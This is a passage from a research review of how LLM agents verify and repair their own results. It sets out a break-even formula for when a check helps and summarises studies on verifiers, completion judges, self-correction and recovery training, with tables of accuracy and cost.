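Suppose a check flags 60% of wrong results (*d*) and the agent repairs half of those (*r*), while the check also flags 10% of correct results (*f*) and the agent breaks 30% of those (*h*). The first two rates are close to the 61% and 49% that Luo and colleagues measured in coding agents. If 40% of results are wrong at first, the check lowers the error rate to about 30% (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.298). If only 5% are wrong, it raises the error rate to about 6.4% (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0635). Out of 1,000 results in the second case, the check flags 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones, and the agent repairs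 15 errors but introduces about 28.

The check helps when *e* × *d* × *r* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*, which means that

*e* > *fh* / (*dr* + *fh*).

With these values, the break-even error rate is 0.03 / 0.33, or 9.1%. If the rates stayed the same, each new round of checking would bring the error rate closer to 9.1% but never below it. The rates may get worse, because the errors that remain are often the hard ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models checking their own answers fixed more than they broke, but became less able to recognize correct answers over repeated rounds.

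Rates from one setting may not apply in another. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), rewriting by the small model Qwen2.5-3B fixed 42.3% of wrong solutions and damaged 2.0% of correct ones under favorable conditions. In a stress test, it fixed 32.0% of wrong solutions and damaged 78.6% of correct ones. Part of *r* may also be due to chance. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), rolling failed runs back to a checkpoint and simply trying again recovered 16% of them, so only recoveries beyond that rate should be credited to a repair method.

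The formula applies to both wrong answers and procedural errors, but the rates can differ because a check can repair the process behind an answer that was already right.

### Fetching the missing evidence

*Why Didn't It Check?* measured both kinds of repair. Qwen3-32B received a table of five candidates and had to identify the one that qualified or answer that the evidence did not establish a single candidate. One value that could change the answer was missing. The model's instructions were to treat this value as unknown, and it could look the value up with one tool call. Each prompt had two hidden versions, and a definite answer given without looking up the value was right in one and wrong in the other.

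Across 64 of these cases, the model gave 21 definite answers without the evidence they required. Ten were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A separate program caught all 21 by trying every possible missing value and checking whether the correct answer changed. It did not need to know the answer to do this. It then fetched the real value and let the model answer again. The model corrected the 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 lucky ones, which now had evidence to support them.

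| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 of 64 (84%) | 64 of 64 (100%) |
| Supported answers | 43 of 64 (67%) | 64 of 64 (100%) |

Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, while the share of supported answers rose by 33. Accuracy rose less because 52% of the unsupported answers were already right (*b* = 11/21 in the earlier accuracy equation), so supporting all of them could correct only the other 48%. The more often unsound runs reach the right answer by luck, the less accuracy reflects repairs to the process. A check that reacted only to wrong answers would have missed more than half of these procedural errors.

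A larger experiment tested whether evidence changed the model's answer or whether another turn was enough. Qwen gave an unsupported answer in 33 of 512 first responses. Each of these conversations was restored to that point and continued in three ways. The model withdrew all 33 answers when it received evidence against them and kept all 33 when the evidence supported them. It also kept all 33 when it received a tool response of the same length and format but with no useful information.

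The task was unusually easy to check, because the program knew which value was missing and could try every alternative. The study didn't measure how often the program would raise a false alarm in ordinary use. Some models may not need such a check, since Gemma 4 looked up the missing value in all 512 of its first responses.

Coding agents can benefit from a much less informative message. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents repaired a third to a half of their failures in one round when told only that verification had failed. They could look for the fault themselves, whereas Qwen had already used its only lookup. The message was also accurate, because they received it only after real failures. But when agents repaired code without knowing what was wrong, they broke things that had worked more often, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Repeating the message for up to eight rounds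 raised the share of failures repaired by GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little improvement after the fourth round.

### Going back to the original request

An agent can also have all the evidence it needs and act on the wrong part of it. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave agents office tasks in which several steps concerned the same person, account or event. One task was to find the Northwind Global account, add a note to it, update its renewal date and email its owner. Another account had a similar name, Northwind Labs.

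One experiment tested recovery from an early mistake by adding a false entry to the agent's history that recorded the wrong account as already identified. It compared several remedies in 1,280 runs each, across eight models. One remedy locked in the first choice for all later steps. Another made a second model call before each action. This call received only the original request and the list of candidates, so the false entry couldn't influence it. If its choice differed from the agent's, the program used the choice from the second call.

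| Remedy | Wrong actions | Unnecessary requests for clarification | Fully correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock in the first choice | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| Second call to the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Second call to a small, cheap model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

The second call to a small model cut wrong actions by 79%, while the lock tripled them. The lock increased wrong actions most when one choice determined another. In tasks like the Northwind example, it raised them from 61 to 1,011, because an agent with the wrong account also emailed the wrong owner.

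But the second call did not help agents finish more tasks. They asked for clarification nearly three times as often, and the share of fully correct runs fell by 4 points. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that asking may be reasonable when the history contradicts the request. An unnecessary question is usually better than a mistake when the action is hard to undo, such as sending an email.

Every run in this test began with a false entry, so the results don't measure how often the second call would replace a correct choice with a wrong one. Locking in the first choice is also less harmful than the table suggests. In runs without false entries, agents switched to the wrong person, account or event in 18% of the runs they had begun correctly, and the lock prevented this.

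Rereading the request works only if the right candidate is available. In the lucky run from the viaduct example, rereading could not have led the agent to the right engineer, because it had found only the composer.

### Making the check mandatory

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared mandatory and optional checks on 31 maths problems. A hidden program replaced at most one tool result per run with a plausible wrong one. For example, an agent that asked a tool to solve *x*² − 11*x* + 24 = 0 received only the root 8, although 3 is also a root.

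With mandatory reflection, the agent had to reconsider its reasoning, tool use and answer before it could finish. Two other setups each offered an optional checking tool. In one, a fresh copy of the model reviewed a result. In the other, the tool tested the result with a different calculation, such as substituting a root into the equation. The table covers only runs in which the agent received a false result. The last three columns combine both models and count any recalculation or cross-check, even if the agent didn't use the optional tool.

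| Setup | Claude Haiku 4.5 right | Claude Sonnet 5 right | Runs with a check | Right when checked | Right when not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21 of 29 (72%) | 22 of 27 (81%) | – | – | – |
| Mandatory reflection | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh review | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional second method | 23 of 29 (79%) | 22 of 26 (85%) | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

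Mandatory reflection restored accuracy to 100%, compared with about 80% for the optional checks. The optional checks nearly always worked when agents used them, but agents often skipped them. Agents used the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the second method in 19 of 55. On problems with genuine tool results, mandatory reflection led each model to distrust a correct result once in 31 runs, which did not lower accuracy.

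Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi caution that this doesn't show reflection is a better kind of check. The agents chose when to use the optional checks, and may have used them mainly when an error was easy to spot. For a fair comparison, the agent would have to use each kind every time.

The 100% figure is also partly due to the design, because the false result appeared only once and the problems were easy enough for the models to solve without the tool. In 11 of the 55 mandatory runs, the agent got the true value by repeating the call. That would not have worked in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the faulty code tool distorted every result in the same way. With so few runs, the improvement over no check was statistically significant for Haiku but not for Sonnet.

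### Recomputing the result

When a problem is too hard to redo mentally, code can provide an independent check. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, built a system that works like this:

1. One agent turns a solution into an ordered list of claims. If the problem asks for every solution or a complete count, the list includes a claim that nothing is missing.
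2. Another agent checks the claims in order, using Python or a solver where needed, and stops at the first failure.
3. The system summarizes what failed and why, and a correcting agent redoes the solution from that point.
4. The system checks the revised solution again, within a limit of three rounds.

The task in one problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that the product of any two neighbors is at most 20, with rotations and reflections counted as different. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly deduced that the neighbors of 7 must be 1 and 2, but it wrongly assumed that 6 could not be next to 1. It therefore found two arrangements for each way of placing 1 and 2 beside 7, and answered 7 × (2 + 2) = 28.

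The checking agent used code to check every arrangement and found 56 valid ones. The correcting agent then located the missing cases, such as 7, 1, 6, 3, 4, 5, 2, and rewrote the argument to give 7 × (4 + 4) = 56. This repaired both the answer and the reasoning. Unlike the numerical search in the olympiad example, the code could cover every case, because there are only 5,040 ways to order seven numbers.

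Across four models and 170 competition problems, the system raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%. The best alternative, Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own solution, reached 50.3%. The published counts are enough to calculate each method's break-even rate.

| Method | Wrong answers repaired (*dr*) | Right answers spoiled (*fh*) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
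| Claim-by-claim checking | 38.7% | 1.7% | 4% |
| ProgCo-Py, which checks answers with a program | 13.2% | 1.0% | 7% |
| Self-Refine | 17.3% | 4.5% | 21% |

The models' initial error rate was 57.8%, far above all three break-even rates. Claim-by-claim checking slightly lowered accuracy on the 30 problems that all four models had solved at the first attempt, where there were no wrong answers to repair.

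In claim-by-claim checking, the first check flagged 78% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. By the end, the system had repaired 50% of the flagged wrong answers (152) and made 25% of the flagged right ones wrong (5).

Some of these "false alarms" were probably real procedural errors. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer *m* for which 289 divides *m*⁴ + 1. The original solution found four candidates, 110, 138, 151 and 179, and correctly answered 110. The check showed that 138 and 151 don't satisfy the condition, and the system replaced them with 155 and 134. This repaired two faulty steps but did not change accuracy, because the answer was still 110.

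Zou and colleagues prove that a solution is correct and complete if its claims cover everything the problem requires, each check is reliable, and every claim passes. In practice, about a quarter of the solutions that passed the first check had wrong answers. One problem asked for every remainder that a formula can produce as *n* runs through the positive integers. The checking agent tried *n* = 1 to 50 and found missing remainders. The system added them, tested the revised answer on the same range, and accepted it. The answer still lacked five remainders, one of which appears at *n* = 51.

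In *VerifiAgent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) compared a checker's performance with and without tools. With tools, a GPT-4o checker correctly judged 85% of solutions to MATH problems, and 86% of the solutions it accepted were right. Without tools, both figures fell to 75%. GPT-4o had solved 69.4% of the problems, so the tools must have raised the share of wrong solutions the checker caught from about a quarter to about two-thirds. They also raised the share of correct solutions it wrongly rejected from 2% to 8%. Removing tools reduced the checker's accuracy by 6 points on general-knowledge questions and by 3 on logic problems.

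The feedback after a failed check matters too. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o only that its solution was incorrect and asked for a new one, accuracy on MATH hardly changed, from 69.4% to 69.7%. When they also explained the error, it rose to 74.9%. But on logic problems, having GPT-4o edit its old solution raised accuracy from 75.3% to 77.3% without an explanation and lowered it to 74.7% with one.

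Simple program checks can avoid most false alarms if the task has clear rules. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that, in a new sample of 120 runs, such checks caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 sound runs. A check that raises no false alarms can't spoil correct results, even when errors are rare. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of 8 cases in which the model had invented something.

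### Checking a step before the agent takes it

A check can also improve the search itself. Before each tool call in *Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate model writes a short rubric listing what the next step should achieve. A verifier compares the proposed call with the rubric before the program runs it. If the call doesn't satisfy the rubric, the agent gets one chance to revise it. Like the veto in *DeReAct*, this check gives another component some control over the agent's next step.

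The rubric writer was trained on 29,866 decision points from research tasks. At each one, three models ranked four possible next steps, and the rubric writer earned more reward the more closely its rubric reproduced their combined ranking.

In one case, the agent had to explain how DepthCrafter, a system that estimates depth in videos, differed from earlier methods. The agent had read only search snippets and was about to run another search. The rubric required opening the original paper, so the verifier rejected the search. The agent then opened the paper and learned that DepthCrafter adapts an existing video model. Ordinary ReAct, which never opened the paper, wrongly answered that DepthCrafter was trained from scratch.

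Kang and colleagues tested each part of the system on science questions with Qwen3-8B as the search agent. The score averages answer completeness, answer precision, and two measures of citation quality.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.76 |
| Untrained rubrics with verification | 72.44 |
| Trained rubrics without verification | 74.08 |
| Trained rubrics with verification | 74.80 |

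Most of the gain came from telling the agent what to look for. Verification added only 0.72 points, although it rejected 21.4% of proposed steps. A difference that small could be due to chance, since the test used about 100 questions and another language model as the judge. The untrained rubrics did not help, so checking against poor criteria can waste effort or mislead the agent. A stronger model may not need special training to write useful rubrics, since Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on another benchmark when it wrote its own.

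This kind of check can prevent a poor search, but it doesn't test what the agent concludes from the results. The lucky run's search for "Josef Pichler" might well have passed a rubric, because the agent made its mistake afterwards.

### Where to check and what it costs

Extra checks use more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a thorough check may be a poor choice when tokens are limited. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, claim-by-claim checking used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. When Zou and colleagues allowed both methods 40,000 tokens after the initial answer, Self-Refine was more accurate (59.4% to 54.7%). With 90,000 tokens, claim-by-claim checking was more accurate (65.9% to 61.8%).

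*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compares two ways of improving a ReAct agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the revision method, a second call reviews the finished run and can rewrite the answer, but it can't use tools. In the retry method, based on the Reflexion technique, the model criticizes its run, plans a new approach and starts again, for up to seven attempts.

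| Task | Revision: accuracy gain | Revision: tokens | Retry: accuracy gain | Retry: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | +0.9 points | 1.35× | +7.7 points | 5.08× |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | +1.5 points | 1.71× | +16.2 points | 5.34× |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | +10.2 points | 1.28× | +9.0 points | 1.53× |

Revision worked well in maths because the run usually contained everything needed to find the mistake. On the factual tasks, agents often failed because they had not found the right evidence, and rereading the run couldn't supply it. This fits the results from *Why Didn't It Check?*, where another turn helped only if it brought new evidence.

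As Simhadri points out, the retry results are too optimistic because the program stopped as soon as an answer matched the reference. A real user has no reference answer to check against. Stopping at a match also meant that the agent could never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so *f* was zero. This rule also makes repeated guessing look like successful correction. FEVER has three possible answers, so an agent that guessed at random on each attempt would hit the right one within seven attempts about 94% of the time.

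Checking only the most important steps can save money. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors at different points in more than 100 workflows and measured how much each one affected the final result. Errors in the last step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first. Among the middle steps, those that combined several earlier results were the most vulnerable. Sherlock checks steps in this order until it reaches a spending limit, and a trained model chooses the type of check for each step.

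Sherlock's checks raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over the same workflows without checks. The choice of check matters because a single check cost up to 53.2 times as much as the step it examined, and some checks made the results less accurate. To save time, Sherlock also lets later steps begin while a check is still running, and redoes them if the check changes the earlier result.

Placing checks where they most improve the final answer can leave procedural errors in place. Ro and colleagues found that middle steps mattered least to the final answer, partly because later steps often corrected their errors. But an unsupported step that happens to lead to the right answer would also appear harmless by this measure. Ensuring a sound process therefore requires also checking some steps whose errors seldom change the answer.

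## When does checking miss the error or do harm?

Researchers can rarely tell from the final answer whether a check missed an error, found one that the agent failed to fix, or led the agent to replace correct work with an error. To tell these failures apart, they need to know whether the result was right before the check, what the check reported, and whether the result was right afterwards.

### Following an error through the checks

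Luo and colleagues collected all three pieces of information for ten agents, each of which attempted the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench2.1 three times. Judge models identified the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official tests, whose results the agent never saw.

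In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in a language that a computer can check. Its first complete proof contained a bad step. The agent ran the proof checker, read the error message and replaced the step. The proof passed when the agent ran the checker again.

Agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of eligible runs, but the checks detected only 61.43% of wrong solutions. The agents then repaired only 49.36% of the errors they had detected, so they fixed about 30 of every 100 wrong solutions.

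| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Right when the check passed | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
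| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed a check were correct, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 1,000 first solutions, about 319 were right and 681 were wrong. The checks passed about 288 of the right ones and 263 of the wrong ones, so a pass raised the chance that a solution was correct from 32% to about 52%. Reports of an error were much more reliable, since 92.65% of them were correct.

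A passed check was weak evidence, partly because checks could be very narrow. A check counted as passed if it confirmed whatever it tested, even if it tested only whether a file existed.

The weakest model in the table detected the largest share of its wrong solutions but repaired fewer than a quarter of the errors it detected. GPT-5.5 repaired three-quarters of the errors it detected but missed half of its wrong solutions. Its mistakes were probably harder to spot because it had avoided the obvious ones. Weaker agents may therefore benefit most from help with repairs, while stronger agents may benefit most from better tests.

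The work agents did between their first complete solution and their final one raised accuracy by 25.4 points on average. This gain is larger than the detection and repair rates suggest. For GPT-5.5, those rates imply that it fixed about 37% of its wrong solutions, but its accuracy gain means it fixed at least 58%. The detection rate covers only the checks an agent made before it first changed its solution in response to one. Later checks evidently caught some of the errors that earlier ones missed.

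The exact percentages also depend on the judge models' labels. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judges labelled 77% to 87% of cases correctly.

### Training agents to recover from their own mistakes

A common way to improve a small model is to train it on complete runs by a stronger one. The corrections in those runs fix the stronger model's mistakes, which may be quite different from the small model's.

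Luo and colleagues tried a method they call Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. The small model works until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over the same session, checks the solution, repairs any errors it finds and checks again. Luo and colleagues kept the successful runs and trained the small model only on the part GLM-5.2 had produced.

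| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained on complete runs | Trained on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
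| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Training on takeovers gave the best results on TerminalBench2.1 for all three models. Training on complete runs hurt performance on SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training, and training on takeovers avoided most of that damage.

Recovery improved too, with the average gain between the first complete solution and the final one rising from 19.7 to 27.0 points. The trained agents spoiled a correct solution in fewer than 2% of runs. First solutions also improved, by 5.5 points, even though the training covered only what happened after them. These figures don't show whether the agents got better at detecting errors or at repairing them, because they combine the two. The method also selects training runs by their final result, so the training data can include weak checks that happened to precede a correct solution.

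Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on takeovers from several models to test whether it matters whose mistakes the training covers. It scored 33.3% after training on examples in which GLM-5.2 took over from Qwen3.5-9B itself, and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had also written the first solution. Each version had only three test runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### When the right evidence doesn't correct the error

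Search agents can fail to correct an error even when the right evidence is available. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested where correction fails. They first asked four open models hard research questions without giving them any documents, and recorded the wrong answers. Then they put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation as if the model had just given it, and supplied passages that contained the right answer.

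Three of the models almost always corrected themselves. The exception was Nemotron-3-Nano, which got 73.2% right with the passages alone but only 57.2% when the conversation also contained its confident wrong answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer instead, its accuracy fell to 40.3%.

An insistent user also lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy, from 94.9% to 82.4%. Nemotron mostly repeated the user's wrong answer, while gpt-oss more often declined to answer. Declining is less harmful than confirming a falsehood, but the user still doesn't get the answer that was in the passages.

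Pagadala and colleagues also let Nemotron and Qwen3.5 search for themselves on about 25 questions each. When the researchers placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. In a separate test with 100 questions, showing 20 results per search instead of 5 raised the share of relevant pages that the agents found by 8.6 points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

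Giving the agents the decisive passage directly worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with giving them an unhelpful passage. Yet in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching despite having the decisive passage from the start, reached the 20-round limit, and returned no answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 cases where it gave a readable answer.

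An agent that doesn't open the right page needs a different fix from one that reads the page and keeps its old answer. An agent that never stops searching needs a better rule for when to answer, and more search results could make the problem worse.

### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

A model can also review its answer without searching or running anything. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that this often made the models of the time less accurate. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. The last column of this table shows the results when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

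| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction partly because they used the answer key in this way, which inflates the results, as it did for Simhadri's retry method. Without the key, the models could not reliably tell whether their answers were right. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on the common-sense questions, where the wrong options were often plausible and being asked to review its answer may have made it more likely to choose one.

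Huang and colleagues identified two other ways to overstate the benefit. If the review prompt explains the task better than the original prompt did, the improvement may come from the explanation. A method that uses several responses also needs to beat a majority vote over the same number of responses to show a benefit. On grade-school maths, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

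The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction can work with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that success with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own errors.

More recent results for unaided review are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on yes-or-no reading questions, grade-school maths and questions about cause and effect. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on cause and effect.

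Two of these cases show why accuracy before the review matters. Llama-3.1-8B in maths and Llama-3.1-70B on the reading questions both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the 70B model only 5.4%, yet the 8B model gained 25.5 points while the 70B model lost 1.1.

The 8B model started with 1,089 wrong answers and 230 right ones, so it had many more answers to fix than to spoil. The 70B model started with 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones. By the formula for when a check helps, its revisions would have broken even if about 13% of its starting answers had been wrong, but only 10.7% were.

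The 8B model's gain may also be partly due to a poor first attempt, since 17.4% is a very low starting score for grade-school maths. Huang and colleagues' warning about weak original prompts could apply here.

Revising only selected answers can avoid some of the damage. Zhang trained programs to predict from a model's first response whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising selectively gained nothing. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, because the records don't establish that the test data were fully separate from the data used to tune the programs.

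### Checks that only confirm

Many current models recheck their work while they reason, without being asked. *Self-Verification Dilemma* examined this in four models solving competition maths problems without tools. Depending on the problem set, about 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error and changed nothing.

Some of those results may still have been wrong. GPT-5 classified a recheck as confirming a result if it revealed no error, so the figure includes rechecks that missed one. Luo and colleagues could tell correct passes from missed errors because they ran official tests on each solution, but no such test existed for each line of these maths solutions.

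The models also spent a larger share of their steps reviewing their own reasoning on MATH500 than on harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where checking was most needed. On the easier sets, more of this reviewing was rechecking results they already had.

Even so, the rechecks were useful overall. When the researchers interrupted every recheck they detected, by inserting a one-sentence instruction to move on, the model's reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models tested. In 2023, asking a model to review its answer usually made it less accurate, but these newer models had learned to check during training.

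The researchers then interrupted only rechecks that seemed unnecessary. For each recheck, a program found 30 similar ones from earlier solutions and interrupted the new one if more than 80% of those had changed nothing. This shortened reasoning by about 8% to 9% and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a minority of the checks, and earlier rechecks can help identify them.

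Checks can also save effort without clearly affecting accuracy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, built an agent that operates desktop programs using Claude Opus 5. The system normally returns a new picture of the window after each successful click or keystroke and reports a failure if it can't deliver the input. Removing these checks lowered the score from 49 to 47 on 49 word-processing and image-editing tasks.

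Neither lost point was due to a missing check. In one task, the user asked the agent to convert uppercase text to lowercase. The agent changed only the passages written entirely in capitals, while the reference solution changed every capital letter. The agent then inspected the saved file and confirmed that its edit was there, but this check could not show that it had misunderstood the request.

In the other task, the agent edited an image, saved it and checked the file. The grading program then couldn't export the image, so the task failed. The same task had also failed in an earlier run with all the checks in place. With only one run of each version, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

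Without the automatic pictures, the agent still checked its work but had to ask to see the screen. On the image-editing tasks, these requests rose from 61 to 195 and the estimated cost rose by 57%. The automatic pictures mainly reduced the cost of checks the agent would have made anyway.

### Rejecting correct actions

A separate verifier can prevent errors, but it can also stop an agent whose approach is correct. *Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution* (Cifani, Bernardi and Cimitile, 2026) describes a system that carries out tasks in phone apps. A verifier reviews each proposed action before the system performs it. For example, it can reject an attempt to type into a search bar that isn't active yet. The system gets up to four attempts to propose an acceptable action.

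On 100 tasks, 60.17% of actions matched the reference solution without the verifier, compared with 53.65% with it. Cifani and colleagues suspect that rejections disrupted sequences of correct actions. They examined 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 14% to the verifier rejecting a correct action. They attributed 38% to the agent choosing the wrong place on the screen, an error that a check of the action's logic might not catch.

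This evidence only suggests that the verifier did harm. Both versions completed just 1% of the tasks, and a valid action counted as wrong if it differed from the reference. The paper also gives 53.65% both as the full system's score and as the baseline for measuring the benefit of better records of past actions. If 53.65% is the score without either feature, the comparison doesn't show that the verifier interfered.

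### Separate checks on actions and completion

*DeReAct* (October 2026) tests two checks on a ReAct agent. A critic reviews each action before the program runs it, and a completion judge decides whether the agent may stop.

On software tasks, the critic checks only for syntax errors and dangerous commands. On GAIA's research questions, it checks only for syntax errors and clear conflicts with the question, such as calculating a temperature in Fahrenheit when the question specifies Celsius. Unlike the verifier in Co-ReAct, it doesn't assess whether the action is a good next step.

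The judge of completion records what the tools have established, but not the agent's unsupported reasoning. It accepts the agent's final answer only if this record supports it. For a GAIA question about what a BBC script contains, for example, a fan's transcript isn't enough to confirm the answer.

The table shows Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. The critic was always Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Each arrow goes from the score with ordinary ReAct to the score with *DeReAct*.

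| Agent | Judge of completion | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.9% → 41.4% (+6.5) | 37.0% → 44.0% (+7.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% → 54.5% (+4.2) | 48.9% → 54.1% (+5.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6% → 56.6% (−5.0) | 65.9% → 64.8% (−1.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% → 62.6% (+1.0) | 65.9% → 65.6% (−0.3) |

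The checks helped the weakest agent most. For Opus, a weaker judge lowered the score on GAIA, while an equally strong judge left it about the same. The weaker judge rejected 95.9% of Opus's proposed final answers, and the equally strong judge rejected 55.7%. These rates count repeated proposals within a run, so they don't mean that 95.9% of runs ended in rejection.

The judge's instructions also mattered. In an earlier setup on SWE-bench Verified, a Haiku judge with brief instructions lowered Opus's score by 4.7 points. Telling the judge to require evidence from tests reduced the loss to 1.8 points, and letting the agent see more of its own history reduced it further, to 1.1. An agent that a judge sends back to work may struggle if it can no longer see what it has already done.

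The effect of each check also varied by benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the critic alone raised the score by 6.6 points, while the completion judge alone lowered it by 3.5. On GAIA, the critic alone added only 0.7 points and the completion judge added 4.9. The judge rejected more than 90% of Qwen3-Coder's final answers on both benchmarks, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether a check is useful.

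An agent can also become very expensive to run if the judge keeps it from stopping. For Qwen3-Coder on GAIA, the median cost per run rose from $0.01 to $0.35 and the average from $0.02 to $3.67. At least 5% of the runs reached the 1,000-step limit. For Opus with an Opus judge, the average cost rose from $1.70 to $4.85 on GAIA but stayed at $3.94 on SWE-bench Verified.

Opus's score on GAIA barely changed, but its process improved. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each answer followed from the information in the run and whether the agent had used the sources the question required. In the table, a run is grounded if it met both conditions. The last three rows apply the earlier accuracy equation to the published percentages and exclude runs that ended without an answer.

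| Opus 4.5 on GAIA | ReAct | *DeReAct* |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded runs (*s*) | 60% | 69% |
| Right when grounded (*a*) | 82% | 77% |
| Right when not grounded (*b*) | 34% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 64% |

If *a* and *b* had stayed the same, the additional grounded runs would have raised accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy rose by only about 1 point because grounded runs were right less often than before. The share of wrong answers with grounded support also rose, from 29% to 44%. The judge of completion probably led some agents to replace a wrong guess with a better-supported answer that was still wrong.

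The 20% grounded share mentioned earlier, for ReAct's successes on GAIA where *DeReAct* failed, is very uncertain. It covers only attempts where Opus 4.5 was both the agent and the judge of completion, and where the judge rejected at least one final answer. The published percentages imply only about 14 such successes, of which about 3 were grounded. In the other setups with Opus as the agent, the grounded share ranged from 33% to 67%.
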